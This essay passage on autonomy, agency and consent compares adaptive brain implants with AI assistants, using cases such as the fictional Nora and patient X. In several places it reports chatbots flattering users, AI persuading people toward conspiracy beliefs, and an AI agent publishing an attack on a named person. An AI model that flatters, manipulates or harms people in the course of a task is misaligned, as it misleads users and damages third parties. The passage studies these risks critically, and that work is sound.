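The best evidence from ordinary use comes from Sharma and colleagues, who used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Rates were substantially higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Some users asked for complete romantic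 messages, including emojis and the time to send them, and apparently sent them almost word for word.

Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic. The team mostly measured the potential for harm, since a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. They also analysed conversations one at a time, so they could not follow anyone's values over months. The slow, personal influence that the formal model describes is therefore still largely unmeasured.

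### Whether the choice is still the person's own

Other people influence all our choices, so influence alone does not make a choice someone else's. Philosophers have proposed several tests for when influence goes too far, and two cases show how these tests differ.

The first is Alex, another fictional character from Kiener and Douglas. He is a student with epilepsy whose implant prevents seizures by changing what he feels like doing. After a long study session, the implant stimulates brain areas linked to fatigue, and he feels a strong urge to rest. Suppose he knew this when he agreed to the implant. The second is Nora on the morning when the chatbot has reassured her and she wants to send the cool email.

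| Test | Alex's urge to rest | Nora's wish to send the email |
|---|---|---|
| Does the person, on reflection, want to act on it? (Frankfurt) | His own | Her own |
| Would they reject it if they knew how it arose? (Christman) | His own | Probably not her own |
| Did it bypass their judgement without their arranging this? (Mele) | His own | Her own, unless the chatbot deceived her |
| Would the process respond to good reasons against it? (Fischer and Ravizza) | Doubtful | Her own |
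| Could they easily resist the influence? (standards for nudges) | Not his own | Her own |

Harry Frankfurt's test is whether people want to be moved by the desires that move them. It distinguishes an addict who hates the craving from one who is glad of it. Alex wants to avoid seizures and is happy to have the urge. If asked over breakfast, Nora would say that her annoyance was justified and that she meant to act on it.

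Her answer counts for less than his because the chatbot has influenced the judgement she uses to give it. Letting her endorsement settle the matter is like letting the converted Bob judge his own conversion. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found something similar in real people. They had AI models argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. Those who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative than those who heard the case against it did, and reported more trust in AI.

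The next two tests concern where the desire came from. John Christman's test is whether the person would reject the desire on learning how it developed. Alex already knows how it developed and does not mind. Nora might well mind if she learned that chatbots often endorse whatever their users have done, and that hers had only her side of the story. Some users in Sharma and colleagues' data reacted similarly after sending messages an AI had drafted. One wrote, "It wasn't me," and another regretted ignoring their own intuition.

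Alfred Mele imagined two equally devoted philosophers, one who acquired her values over many years and one who acquired the same values overnight through brainwashing. Only their histories can explain why the second woman's values seem less her own. Mele's test is whether the values bypassed the person's capacity to weigh them. Alex's implant does bypass his judgement, but he arranged for it to do so. Nora's chatbot gave her a reason she could have rejected, which was that anyone so tired would have forgotten. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) similarly distinguishes persuasion, which offers reasons that people can inspect, from manipulation, which gets round this by deceiving them. Whether Nora's chatbot deceived her depends on whether its reassurance was an honest assessment or just the reply most likely to please.

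The historical tests share a weakness with the formal model, because both require someone to decide which influences count against a desire. Parents, teachers and friends shaped Nora's desires long before any chatbot did, and she never agreed to most of that influence. Christman's answer is that the person's own objection decides, but this depends on how well informed and independent the person is by then.

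John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza say the process that produces an action must be able to recognise good reasons for acting differently and to act on at least some of them. Nora passes this test easily, because she would have discarded the cool email if her brother had written that he had hurt his back in the move. Alex's result depends on how strong the stimulation is. He passes if he could shake off the urge to lie down when a friend needed a lift to hospital, and fails if he would lie down regardless. Fischer and Ravizza also require the process to be the person's own, so the history of that process matters too.

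Kiener and Douglas rightly point out that the urge usually coincides with a good reason to rest, but then the implant is tracking the reason and Alex is following the implant. Robert is worse off, because his implant removes the anxiety that would have alerted him to the risks. Rainey and Erden worry that people who use closed-loop devices to fix their mental state in advance may make themselves less able to respond to reasons later.

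Responding to reasons is not enough when the reasons are false. If Hackenburg and colleagues are right that AI persuades mainly by supplying more information, the people it persuades roughly meet this test. Yet in Costello and colleagues' experiments, models allowed to lie could raise belief in a conspiracy as well as lower it. Instructing the model to give only accurate information sharply reduced its ability to promote the conspiracy, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief. Both remedies change the information people receive without changing how they reason, which suggests that faulty reasoning was not the main problem.

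Kiener and Douglas borrow the standard of ease of resistance from the debate about nudges, which are changes in how options are presented, such as putting the salad at the front of a canteen. Defenders of nudges say they should be easy to avoid. Alex's urge is not easy to avoid, so it fails this standard. Kiener and Douglas nonetheless think the implant may increase his autonomy, by which they mean his capacity to make and carry out decisions in line with his values. They compare it to a guardrail that keeps him on a path he chose. They therefore treat ease of resistance as only a rough indicator.

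The chatbot meets the same standard, since Nora could have closed the window at any point. But people may resist AI less than they could, even when resisting is easy, because they see nothing to gain from it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants debated a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a partner who took the other side. An AI wrote all the partner's replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people thought an AI had no real opinion to change, so arguing seemed pointless.

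Kiener and Douglas distinguish two kinds of transparency: knowing in general what a device does, and knowing each time it does it. They would always require the first and add the second only where it helps, since constant alerts can cause anxiety. An assistant could tell Nora once that it tends to agree with people, or say so beside its reply about her brother. The note beside the reply would probably be more useful to her, because a general warning is easy to forget in the middle of a quarrel.

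Neither case supports relying on one test alone. Ease of resistance counts against Alex's implant, even though it serves a goal he chose, but not against Nora's chatbot, even though it may have led her away from a goal she already had, keeping peace with her brother. I think Christman's question gives the right answer in both cases, at least as far as the stories go, but Nora needs information to answer it. She could get some of it by opening a new chat, describing the quarrel as her brother would, and seeing whether the chatbot agreed with him just as readily.

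## One agent or two

Frankfurt's, Christman's and the other tests of an authentic choice assume that a person is separate from what influences her. That assumption fits Nora and her chatbot better than it fits a patient whose implant helps to produce her moods and intentions all day. Some philosophers regard such a device as a second agent, some as a part of the person, and others as a tool. The choice between these views affects who could have wronged the patient, and whose action it is when she acts on a mood the device produced.

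### When a machine's output is the user's action

According to the standard causal theory, an event is an action if the agent's intention causes it in the right way. When Nora waves to a neighbour, her intention to greet him sets off signals to her muscles, and her arm goes up. If a gunman's intention to shoot frightens him so much that his finger shakes and pulls the trigger, the shot does not count as an action, because his intention caused it only through an accident he did not control. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

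A BCI adds a link to the chain from intention to outcome, which Mehta (2025), in *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum*, writes as X ⇒ M ⇒ Y. The user forms an intention (X) and imagines a movement (M), and software turns the resulting brain activity into an output such as a moving cursor (Y). Moving the cursor is then a non-basic action, one a person does by doing something else. Turning on a light by flipping a switch is also non-basic, but it is clearly still an action. Glannon (2014), in *Prostheses for the will*, holds that the person's own act of forming and executing an intention moves the cursor.

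The extra link matters when something goes wrong. *When Thinking is Doing* (Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu, 2020) compares two men who each punch Alex during an argument and then say they did not mean to. Sam used his own arm, and hardly anyone would believe him, because people control their arms well. Bob has a robotic arm that moves when he vividly imagines moving it. He may have pictured the punch without deciding to throw it, or the decoder may have mistaken another signal for a command. But if Bob decided to punch and the arm moved as he intended, he punched Alex just as Sam did.

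Rainey and colleagues conclude that people should generally treat BCI acts like ordinary ones, perhaps as a complicated kind of tool use, like catching a ball with a net. They also think that a user's control will always be limited, because nobody knows what in the brain marks the step from having a plan to carrying it out. Someone reading a newspaper may intend for half an hour to make coffee before getting up to do it. A device that cannot detect that step may act on a mere plan or a daydream. The limit is less severe for devices with a release signal, which lets users mark the step themselves.

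Mehta reaches a similar problem from Alfred Mele's account of intentional action, which requires that the intention represent the movement accurately and that the person guide its execution. Noland Arbaugh, the first person with a Neuralink brain implant, has played chess by imagining the cursor moving. Suppose he pictures a bishop's move while still considering it, and the software plays it. He pictured the move voluntarily but did not intend to make it. Mehta calls this the contemplation conundrum, the problem that some BCI outputs may be voluntary but unintentional.

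An action can also be intentional under one description and not under another. In Mehta's example, a man flips a switch to light a room and turns on the heating instead. Similarly, Ivo, whose decoder printed "yes" when he meant "no", intentionally answered the nurse but did not intentionally say "yes".

Some BCIs only monitor their users. A system that detects tiredness and adjusts the room responds to the user's brain activity, but it carries out no intention, so on the causal theory its output is not the user's action. Gmail's ranking of Nora's inbox is similar. She helped to cause it by writing to her brother often, but she did not rank the messages.

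The general public seems to accept that BCI users perform actions through their devices. The editorial *Understanding Technology, Changing the World* reports that a German survey found strong support for counting BCI-mediated acts as human actions.

On the causal theory, a BCI output is the user's action only if it starts from the user's own intention. Tesink and colleagues describe an implant that stimulates a woman's brain so that she forms the intention to wave at an acquaintance, and this intention then raises her arm in the usual way. On the causal theory she waved, because the theory doesn't restrict where an intention comes from. The device also contributed by stimulating her brain, so the wave may have two agents.

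### Patient X

Tesink and colleagues imagine a patient, X, who has depressive symptoms and a brain implant. The implant records her brain activity, interprets it and stimulates her brain in a pattern that a self-learning algorithm keeps adjusting. Before the operation, X learned that the algorithm would adapt over time to signs of depression in her brain. She also learned that the stimulation would steady her mood by acting on the serotonin system, as the antidepressants she had already tried do, but that it would respond to the state of her brain from moment to moment.

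Several months later, the device detects the start of a depressive episode and responds with a pattern it has never used before, stimulating the brain's dopamine-based reward circuitry. The episode does not develop, so the treatment has succeeded by the device's measure. But X feels a drug-like euphoria, becomes impulsive and loses some of her self-control.

X's implant is imaginary, but real patients have had the same side effect. Glannon (2014), in *Philosophical reflections on therapeutic brain stimulation*, notes that deep brain stimulation has made some depressed patients manic by overstimulating the reward system, and has left some Parkinson's patients with compulsions and addictions. X's case is new in that software, rather than a clinician, moves the treatment towards the reward circuits.

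Tesink and colleagues argue that X's consent may not have covered this stimulation. If it did not, someone or something may have infringed her rights over her own mind. They doubt that the designers or the doctor did so, which leaves the device. The designers' control over the algorithm's decisions shrinks with every new input it learns from. The doctor did not choose the new pattern and may learn of it only afterwards. The doctor could switch the device off, but that does not make the doctor the one who infringed her rights, just as a nurse who could stop a surgeon from performing an unauthorised operation is not the one performing it.

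### Three ways to count

Whether the device can infringe X's rights depends on whether it is an agent distinct from her, because people normally hold such rights only against others. For example, someone who suddenly recalls a painful event has not violated her own mind. Tesink and colleagues consider three possibilities. Which one holds also affects whether the doctor could be complicit, because complicity requires a wrong by someone else.

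| View | Did the device infringe X's rights? | Is a doctor who knowingly lets it continue complicit? |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate agents | Yes, as another person could | Possibly |
| One agent | No | No, though she may be negligent |
| Hybrid | Only if the two were acting separately | Only if the two were acting separately |

On the two-agent view, the device has something like a belief (that stimulation is necessary) and something like an intention (to stimulate in a certain way). X has her own beliefs and intentions, some of which the device has caused. This is the usual picture of a closed loop, in which two things take turns affecting each other.

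On the one-agent view, the implant has become another source of input to X's thinking, like her visual cortex. If it produces many of her mental states, it may be impossible to separate its contribution from hers. The euphoria would then be no more of an infringement than a memory that comes to mind unprompted.

On the hybrid view, X and the device are separate agents that sometimes act as one. Who authored the action depends on whether they were acting separately or as one when the stimulation changed, and Tesink and colleagues admit that this may be hard to tell.

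Tesink and colleagues also assume that the device can be a moral agent. They rely on a deliberately undemanding standard from Floridi and Sanders, who count a system as an agent if it operates on its own, interacts with its surroundings and adapts, and as a moral agent if its actions also have moral consequences. The system does not need consciousness or understanding. By that standard, a spam filter that learns from its user and deletes a job offer is a moral agent. Tesink and colleagues acknowledge that many philosophers require more. They also set aside whether the device could be to blame, so they can say, on their two-agent view, that the device did something wrong and leave open who, if anyone, should answer for it.

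### Is the device an agent at all?

Kellmeyer, Cochrane and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Closed-Loop Medical Devices on the Autonomy and Accountability*, argue for treating some devices as agents. They would not call a device autonomous if it works like a thermostat, delivering a pulse whenever brain activity crosses a threshold. The seizure stimulator, which uses line length, fits that description. But if a device learns from the patient's data until its engineer can no longer predict exactly what it will do, they think it has some autonomy and meets their criteria for moral agency.

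Unpredictability alone isn't enough to support that argument. A roulette wheel is unpredictable, but nobody thinks it decides anything. Kellmeyer and colleagues also require adaptive decision-making, which a roulette wheel lacks, but a system can adapt without understanding what it is doing to someone. X's implant had months of data about her brain but couldn't understand that euphoria might lead to her losing a job.

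Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, distinguishes three levels of autonomy. At the operational level, a system reacts to what happens; at the strategic level, it compares possible courses of action; and at the moral level, an agent can take a stand on its own behaviour and answer to norms. Richter holds that devices can reach only the first two levels, because their dispositions determine what they do, much as sugar dissolves in water. On this view, X's implant changed its strategy but did not wrong her.

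Richter adds that patients can hand over the operational and strategic levels without threatening their own moral autonomy. That seems right for a device that steadies a tremor. X's case is a counterexample, because a change of strategy reduced the self-control she needs to act on her own judgement. What a device can safely decide depends on both the level of the decision and the mental capacities it affects.

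Others would call all these devices tools. *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces*, a literature review, cites ethicists who compare BCIs with cars, and the users Kögel and colleagues interviewed took a similar view. The comparison works well for a cursor that waits for a command, but less well for X, who did not use her implant as she would a hammer. If the implant was anyone's tool, it was the clinic's or the manufacturer's, and the tool view then leads back to the people Tesink and colleagues had ruled out.

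### How a device could become part of someone

In a 2017 chapter that Tesink and colleagues quote, Glannon argues that sharing control with an implant is not fundamentally different from sharing it with the unconscious processes of a normal brain. People don't consciously direct the brain circuits that keep their walk steady. A Parkinson's patient whose implant steadies those circuits is no less in control for not thinking about the electrodes while walking.

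His 2014 paper on brain stimulation attaches two conditions: the device must connect in the right way with the circuits that regulate behaviour, and the person must endorse the resulting mental states as the real sources of her actions. He counts mania as a disruption because a healthy person would not persistently endorse it. X's device does not meet the second condition, even if she enjoys the euphoria while it lasts. Glannon's argument therefore supports the one-agent view for a device that restores a patient's control, but not for X's.

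Tesink and colleagues mention an objection that applies even when the device works properly. If the state that causes X's behavior belongs to the implant and not to her, the causal chain may be deviant, and the behavior may not be her action. So the one-agent view seems to need the further claim that the device is part of her mind.

The best-known defence of such a claim is the extended mind thesis, which Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and relies on a notebook he always carries. They argue that when he looks up a museum's address, the notebook does for him what memory does for other people, and so is part of his mind. But Otto wrote the entries himself and they stay as he wrote them, whereas X's implant is more like a notebook in which somebody else also writes.

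Goering and colleagues avoid the question of where a mind ends. They call agency relational, meaning that people generally act with help from others. In later work that Tesink and colleagues quote, Goering, Brown and Klein write that agency often involves other people taking up one's intentions and helping to carry them out. A nurse who knows Ivo well enough to read his face does this for him, and a device could too, as "a supportive helper". This account doesn't help much in deciding how many agents there are, but it provides a useful test of whether the device helps the person do what she set out to do. X wanted relief from depression, and her device helped with that, but she had not set out to become impulsive.

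If agency is relational, it should not matter whether the helper is inside the skull. Racine, Quintal and Sample (2017) make this point in *Neuroessentialism in discussions about the impact of closed loop technologies*, a reply to Goering and colleagues, who had concluded that closed-loop devices outside the brain pose no significant issues for identity and agency. Racine and colleagues think that a truly relational account, together with emerging evidence about the artificial pancreas, shows that such devices do pose significant issues. The artificial pancreas measures blood sugar and delivers insulin. Their argument could also apply to AI assistants, which act on a person entirely from outside.

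### Can a person and a machine intend something together?

The hybrid view borrows from theories of collective action, of which the philosopher Michael Bratman's is one of the most influential. On his account, two people share an intention to do something if each intends that they do it together, their plans for doing it are compatible, and both know all this about each other. In his example, two people set out to paint a house, one meaning to paint it red and the other blue. They are not painting it together in his sense unless one of them gives way.

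Tesink and colleagues doubt that a patient and an implant can meet the condition of mutual knowledge. The implant may track what the patient intends, but she cannot see its algorithm's goal. She could learn exactly how a simple device such as a seizure stimulator works, but its threshold is not an intention she can share. Devices whose behaviour looks more goal-directed are usually harder to inspect.

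A user may not need to see everything, though. People who paint a house together know each other's aims and main plans, not each other's brain processes. X knew that the device was supposed to prevent depressive episodes, and roughly how. If she and the device can be said to have had a common plan, the device departed from it when it moved to the reward circuits, like a painter who switches from blue to red without telling anyone. The hybrid view could then imply that X and her device acted together until the switch and separately afterwards, a conclusion that Tesink and colleagues leave open. But on this reading, the conclusion depends mostly on what she had agreed to and very little on the device's supposed intentions.

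Unlike implants, AI agents can state a plan in words. If Nora asks one to patch things up with her brother, it can reply that it will apologise and offer help with the move next weekend. She can then correct the plan, which brings the two of them closer to meeting Bratman's conditions than any implant could. But the plan shows her only part of what influences the result. Training on human approval may tilt the message towards what Nora will like reading, rather than what will reconcile her brother, which is what she wants. The two aims often lead to the same email, but when they don't, she may not be able to tell from the plan.

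### The assistant as part of the self

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, apply the one-agent view to AI directly. They argue that AI increasingly takes part in how people direct their attention, reason and decide, and that safety has to come from designing the person and the AI as a single thinking system in which each limits the other, rather than from constraining AI as if it were an outsider. People would keep the goals and value judgements, and AI would contribute large-scale pattern recognition and fast information processing.

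This is a position paper, and it reports no experiment of its own. It does suggest ways to measure how closely a person and an AI are coupled. One is the mutual information between their decisions, which is the amount that one party's decisions reveal about the other's:

I = H(person) + H(AI) − H(both together)

H is uncertainty, in bits. Suppose Nora and her assistant each answer a series of yes-or-no questions, and each says yes half the time, so that H is 1 bit for each of them. If their answers are independent, the pair's uncertainty is 2 bits and I is 0. If they always agree, the pair's uncertainty is 1 bit, and I = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit.

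The score is also 1 if Nora always does the opposite of what the assistant recommends. It is 1 whether she copies the assistant or the assistant has learned to predict her. The researchers' other suggestion, to measure how far a person's conclusions differ from the AI's, would distinguish agreement from defiance but not copying from prediction. Neither measure can show that two parties have become one. Many long-married couples, for example, would score highly on the first but are still two agents.

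Gutoreva and colleagues warn of "cognitive surrender", handing judgement over to a machine without reflection, and they stress source monitoring, the habit of keeping track of where a belief came from. This is hard to reconcile with their main proposal. If the thought that her brother overreacted counts as Nora's own because her assistant is part of her, she has less reason to remember that a chatbot suggested it.

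They could reply that people also check themselves, for instance by doubting a memory or sleeping on a decision. But Nora has a lifetime's experience of her own memory and knows much more about when it fails than about when an assistant does. She is safer treating the assistant's suggestions as somebody else's advice, even if it affects her thinking as intimately as Gutoreva and colleagues believe.

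### Does the one-agent view excuse the maker?

If X and her implant are one agent, the implant cannot infringe her rights. Tesink and colleagues add that this holds only if no other person is infringing her rights, but they have already argued that the designers' control fades as the algorithm learns. If both arguments are right, X would have an unwanted change to her mind that nobody imposed on her.

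That conclusion is hard to accept. Someone who spikes a stranger's drink can't excuse the act by saying the drug now works through the victim's own nervous system. How something became part of a person still matters afterward. Unconscious processes in a normal brain are different, because no company designed them.

The designers' control also fades less than the argument suggests. An algorithm can stimulate only through electrodes somebody placed and within limits somebody set. Tesink and colleagues consider requiring the device to consult a doctor before certain actions, but object that waiting could be dangerous at the start of an acute episode. A fixed ban on stimulating the reward circuits would involve no waiting. Kellmeyer and colleagues mention a related argument, that the programmer decides how much freedom the system gets and so remains accountable however autonomous it becomes.

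The point is clearer with AI assistants, because a company can replace the model behind one overnight. If the assistant were part of Nora, replacing its model would count as Nora changing her mind.

The one-agent view can also burden the user. If MJ Rathbun and its operator had been a single agent, the attack on Scott Shambaugh would have been the operator's own act, whether or not the operator had read it. The operator preferred to describe the post as a second agent's decision. Makers gain from the one-agent view and users from the two-agent view, so either party's claim about the number of agents may be self-serving. Whatever the number, someone could have prevented the harm in both cases. X's designers could have put the reward circuits off limits, and Rathbun's operator could have read the post before it was published.

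## Consent to a system that keeps changing

X agreed to an adaptive implant, and its adaptation made her euphoric and impulsive. Whether she agreed to these effects depends on what valid consent requires. A person needs the relevant information, the capacity to decide and freedom from undue pressure, and what happens afterwards must fall within the scope of what they accepted.

In England and Wales, as Meier and D'Sa (2025) explain in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, the law presumes that anyone over 16 has capacity. People lack capacity for a particular decision if an impairment of the mind or brain stops them from understanding, retaining or weighing the relevant information, or from communicating a choice, so a patient may have capacity for a simple decision but not a complicated one.

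An adaptive system makes each of these requirements harder to meet. For *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* (2020), Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues interviewed 23 researchers, nearly all of them working on adaptive DBS, and 74% raised informed consent as a concern. One wondered whether patients can consent to automatic adjustments, because it is "almost as though the intervention is changing at each time point". Others worried that patients might feel pressured to take part, since some have no other treatment that helps and their own doctor may be running the trial.

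Pressure of that kind affects many trials of last-resort treatments. Adaptive devices add two problems, because nobody can fully describe in advance how they will behave later, and because they may alter the judgement a patient would use to reconsider.

### Agreeing to a range of outcomes

Tesink and colleagues argue that agreeing to a device that adjusts itself is different from agreeing to everything it then does. They compare it with an operation to remove an ovarian cyst, during which the surgeon notices spots that might indicate another, non-life-threatening disease and carries out a second procedure. The patient's consent to the first procedure probably does not cover the second, so the surgeon should have asked her. If consent to an adaptive implant covered every later change, the device would have a freedom that surgeons do not have.

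However, people do consent to a range of interventions. An anaesthetist adjusts the dose throughout an operation while the patient is unconscious, and nobody thinks this exceeds what the patient agreed to. Tesink and colleagues accept that consent usually authorises interventions within constraints, and that a doctor may let a device carry them out. The disagreement is therefore about who sets the range and how.

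The surgery analogy fits X's case, because her doctor had described stimulation of the serotonin system, not of the reward circuits. It would fit much less well if the doctor had told her that the device might also stimulate those circuits, that this can make people manic, and what would happen if it did. She could then have accepted the risk or refused the implant.

A range can also be so wide that it excludes nothing, and agreeing to "whatever keeps the depression away" would be carte blanche again. A useful test is whether somebody could tell afterwards that the device had left the range. A list of permitted electrodes and a maximum current pass easily. "Mood within normal limits" is harder to check, though it is closer to what the patient cares about.

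Even a device that stays within its range can do something unwelcome. A researcher interviewed by Muñoz and colleagues imagined a device that mistakes a patient's happiness at a family wedding for the start of mania and brings the depression back. Richter discusses the opposite error, in which an implant relieves a woman's sadness at a funeral. Patients who knew such errors could happen have consented to the risk, much as people who take a drug accept its known side effects. They still need a way to stop the device when an error occurs.

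### Which state should decide

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a man with Parkinson's disease in the Netherlands who had to make a decision about the deep brain stimulation (DBS) that was impairing his judgement. He was 62 and had received DBS for three years when it made him manic, and a mood stabiliser did not help. He behaved chaotically, overestimated his own importance, ran up serious debts and was no longer mentally competent.

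When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his insight and judgement returned, but his movement symptoms became so severe that he was bedridden. No setting in between restored his judgement and also controlled his movement symptoms. He could live in a nursing home with a clear mind, or on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and manage daily tasks acceptably.

The doctors considered him competent when he was not being stimulated, and in that state he chose stimulation and admission to a ward. He went to the regional psychiatric hospital under a legal commitment, as he wished.

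He was competent in only one of his two states, so it was clear which state's decision counted. But Richter quotes the philosopher Walter Glannon, who found it paradoxical that the man used his autonomy to consent to a treatment that would take it away. Another philosopher, Felicitas Kraemer, suggested that he may have felt more authentic with the stimulation on. Richter objects that this is speculation, because nobody recorded the patient saying so. His choice hardly needs that explanation, since he would have been bedridden without the stimulation.

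Reviewing his decision would be harder than making it. If he asked for a change on the ward, he would be in a state in which his doctors thought him incompetent. To consult him properly, they would have to turn down the stimulation, which would leave him unable to get up while he considered the question. He could have agreed in advance to reviews at fixed intervals, but each would have put him through some hours of severe symptoms.

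Patients are sometimes more competent with stimulation on than off. Meier and D'Sa imagine Margaret, whose epilepsy responds well to DBS. Without stimulation, her seizures make it difficult for her to retain and weigh information, so her doctors should check that the device is on before asking for her consent. If any patient with DBS seems to lack capacity, Meier and D'Sa recommend switching the device from on to off, or off to on, at least once and asking again.

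A harder situation arises when a patient is competent in both states and chooses differently. In another invented case, Ruth has DBS for Parkinson's disease and learns that she has bowel cancer. She can have a simple operation that would improve her quality of life but leave the cancer, or a longer one that would try to remove it. At her first consultation, with the device on, her mood is low and she cannot face the longer operation. At the second, with the device off, she feels better and is more willing to have it. Meier and D'Sa describe five ways to proceed:

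| Which decision counts | Result for Ruth | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The one from her usual state (device on) | Simple operation | Her usual settings may change later |
| The latest | Longer operation | She may spend little time in that state |
| The earliest | Simple operation | She had the least time to reflect |
| The one she makes after reviewing her reasons from both states | Up to her | She always reviews them in one state or the other |
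| Neither, because doctors adjust the options until she makes the same choice in both states | A new plan, if one exists | She may end up with little real choice |

The law favours the latest competent decision, so Ruth's treatment would depend on the order of her appointments. If the device had been off at the first and on at the second, her latest decision would have been for the simple operation. That is a good reason to ask her why she made each choice.

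Meier and D'Sa do not rank the five approaches. They think it is more urgent that doctors make the comparison at all, though a competent patient may refuse to have the device switched off. Ruth's low mood is a side effect, so her doctors could also look for a setting that treats her movement without lowering her mood.

The comparison has limits. Switching off an implant that treats a psychiatric disorder could cause extreme distress or put the patient in danger. After long use, some effects of stimulation may become permanent, leaving the patient no unstimulated state to return to. A closed-loop device's output may also differ between morning and afternoon, so doctors would have to compare several "on" states or accept that the patient's usual state includes the variation.

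Closing an AI assistant does not reliably end its influence either, because a conversation can change Nora's opinion for weeks. A day without the assistant would therefore be a weak check on its influence.

### When someone has to give up an implant

Rita Leggett, whom ethicists call "patient R", lost her seizure-warning implant against her wishes. In *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023) ask whether merging so closely with a machine raises human rights issues. In *Non-voluntary BCI explantation*, Cassinadri and Ienca (2024) describe the removal as a break in her sense of agency and self.

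Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 publications on removing neural implants in *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*. They report that the patient in Gilbert's study felt confused, disoriented and anxious after removal. They also warn that such studies lacked a thorough psychological assessment before implantation, which makes it hard to tell what removal caused. Patient R had also lost the warnings, which would distress anyone who had planned her days around them.

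Zhao and Lin (2026), in *Consent in flux*, think that a patient's valid agreement at the start to have a device implanted and later removed may no longer justify removal after she has lived with the device, because she could not have known beforehand what it would be like to depend on it. They give this most weight when a device has become part of how a person acts.

One proposed sign that a person has integrated with a device is that they blame themselves for its errors. This sign is doubtful, because the interviewed users of brain-computer interfaces who blamed themselves most readily were beginners.

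Patient R's objection does not depend on the claim that the implant was part of her. Removing an implant is surgery, and a competent adult can ordinarily refuse surgery, whatever she signed earlier. Zhao and Lin similarly note that advance directives generally do not bind a competent person who has changed her mind.

Patients have the right to refuse an operation, but that right does not keep their device working. According to the BMJ blog post, sponsors and researchers have no legal duty to maintain an implant after a trial unless the trial agreement requires it, which it usually does not. Patients may therefore accept removal because nobody offers them an alternative.

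Payment rules can have the same effect. Zhao and Lin point out that China's Hubei province has a set price of 3,139 yuan for removing an invasive BCI, but no matching arrangement for patients who want to keep one.

Some writers would give patients stronger rights. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* suggests that the right to mental integrity could protect an implant that has become part of someone's mind. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* asks whether manufacturers should keep property rights in devices that have become part of a person's body. Such rights might stop a company from reclaiming an implant, but they would not help much if the company went bankrupt.

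Zhao and Lin's most practical proposal is to treat leaving a study and losing the device as separate decisions. Where the device has become integrated, patients would keep it unless it posed a serious health risk that doctors could not manage. Zhao and Lin acknowledge that an old implant may lose technical support, cost money to maintain and make it harder to fit a newer one.

One researcher told Muñoz and colleagues about a compromise in which participants would receive a rechargeable device that does not sense brain activity when the trial ends. They would lose the adaptive function but could have open-loop stimulation for perhaps nine years.

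Keeping an implant can harm a patient, and so can removing it. Of the publications that Vooijs and colleagues reviewed, 83 reported removing all or part of a device because of medical complications, most often infection. But a few Parkinson's patients nearly died when their symptoms returned severely after they lost deep brain stimulation (DBS). In one study, a woman with OCD got no relief from her obsessions but became noticeably happier and asked to continue treatment. The treatment had failed in its original aim, but she had a good reason to want it.

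Consenting to an implant also means consenting to years of upkeep. *Beyond Innovation* (Pateraki and Gilbert, 2026) draws on 45 interviews about DBS in Greece, 19 of them with patients who had undergone it. Keeping an older system useful involves adjusting its settings, changing medication and replacing the battery unit.

Takis, a 68-year-old with Parkinson's, was eligible for DBS but refused it. He did not want metal in his brain, and he doubted that the Greek health service would be there when the device needed repair. A description of the surgery alone would leave out this second concern.

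### Ways to keep consent current

None of the proposals below was designed for AI assistants, but each can be tried on one. Suppose Nora accepted her assistant's terms with one click two years ago. Since then, the assistant has stored details from her conversations, and the company has replaced the underlying model several times. When she clicked, she could not have known what the assistant would remember or how later models would use it.

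**Staged consent.** *From trade-offs to translation* calls one-time consent insufficient for systems that keep changing after people start using them. Zhao and Lin propose renewing consent when the patient has gained reliable control of the device, when the device begins to affect daily life or the patient's sense of self, as a trial nears its end, and whenever the patient asks about keeping or removing it. In ordinary care, they suggest a yearly review.

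For Nora, the equivalent would be a review after the first month that showed her what the assistant had stored and let her delete it. She would be due another when she moved from asking about recipes to asking about her family, where bad advice can do more harm. But a patient has this discussion with a person who can ask further questions. Nora would probably get a pop-up from a company that wants her to keep using the assistant, and she might dismiss it as quickly as she accepted the original terms.

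**Preset limits.** Researchers told Muñoz and colleagues that devices should work within safe stimulation settings and that clinicians should be able to intervene. Such limits suit a fast device because they do not interrupt it. But the same setting can have different effects as an illness progresses. According to Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, the Dutch patient at first had some margin between too little stimulation to move well and too much to think clearly. That margin shrank as his disease advanced, so a limit that protected him early on might have been useless later.

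Nora could set firm limits on an AI assistant's actions, such as forbidding it to send an email without her approval or to use its information about her health. Its advice is much harder to limit in this way, because flattery can't be measured as an electric current can.

**Asking each time.** One researcher suggested that an adaptive stimulator could alert patients before changing its output and let them override it. Richter doubts this is practical for a device that acts several times a day, and a seizure stimulator may act thousands of times. Approval at each step suits Nora's emails better, if she receives few enough to read them.

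Tesink and colleagues' argument implies that a patient should consent again when treatment departs significantly from the agreed plan. Somebody then has to decide which changes are significant. A small threshold adjustment at a check-up probably isn't, but a new target in the brain is. Regulators may also have to approve an update, but their approval does not replace the patient's consent.

Nora could make an informed choice more easily than Ruth. Software could show Nora the old and new models' answers to the same question side by side, with and without her stored memories, whereas Ruth cannot be on and off stimulation at once. If the new model sided with Nora against her brother much more readily, she would see that before accepting the update.

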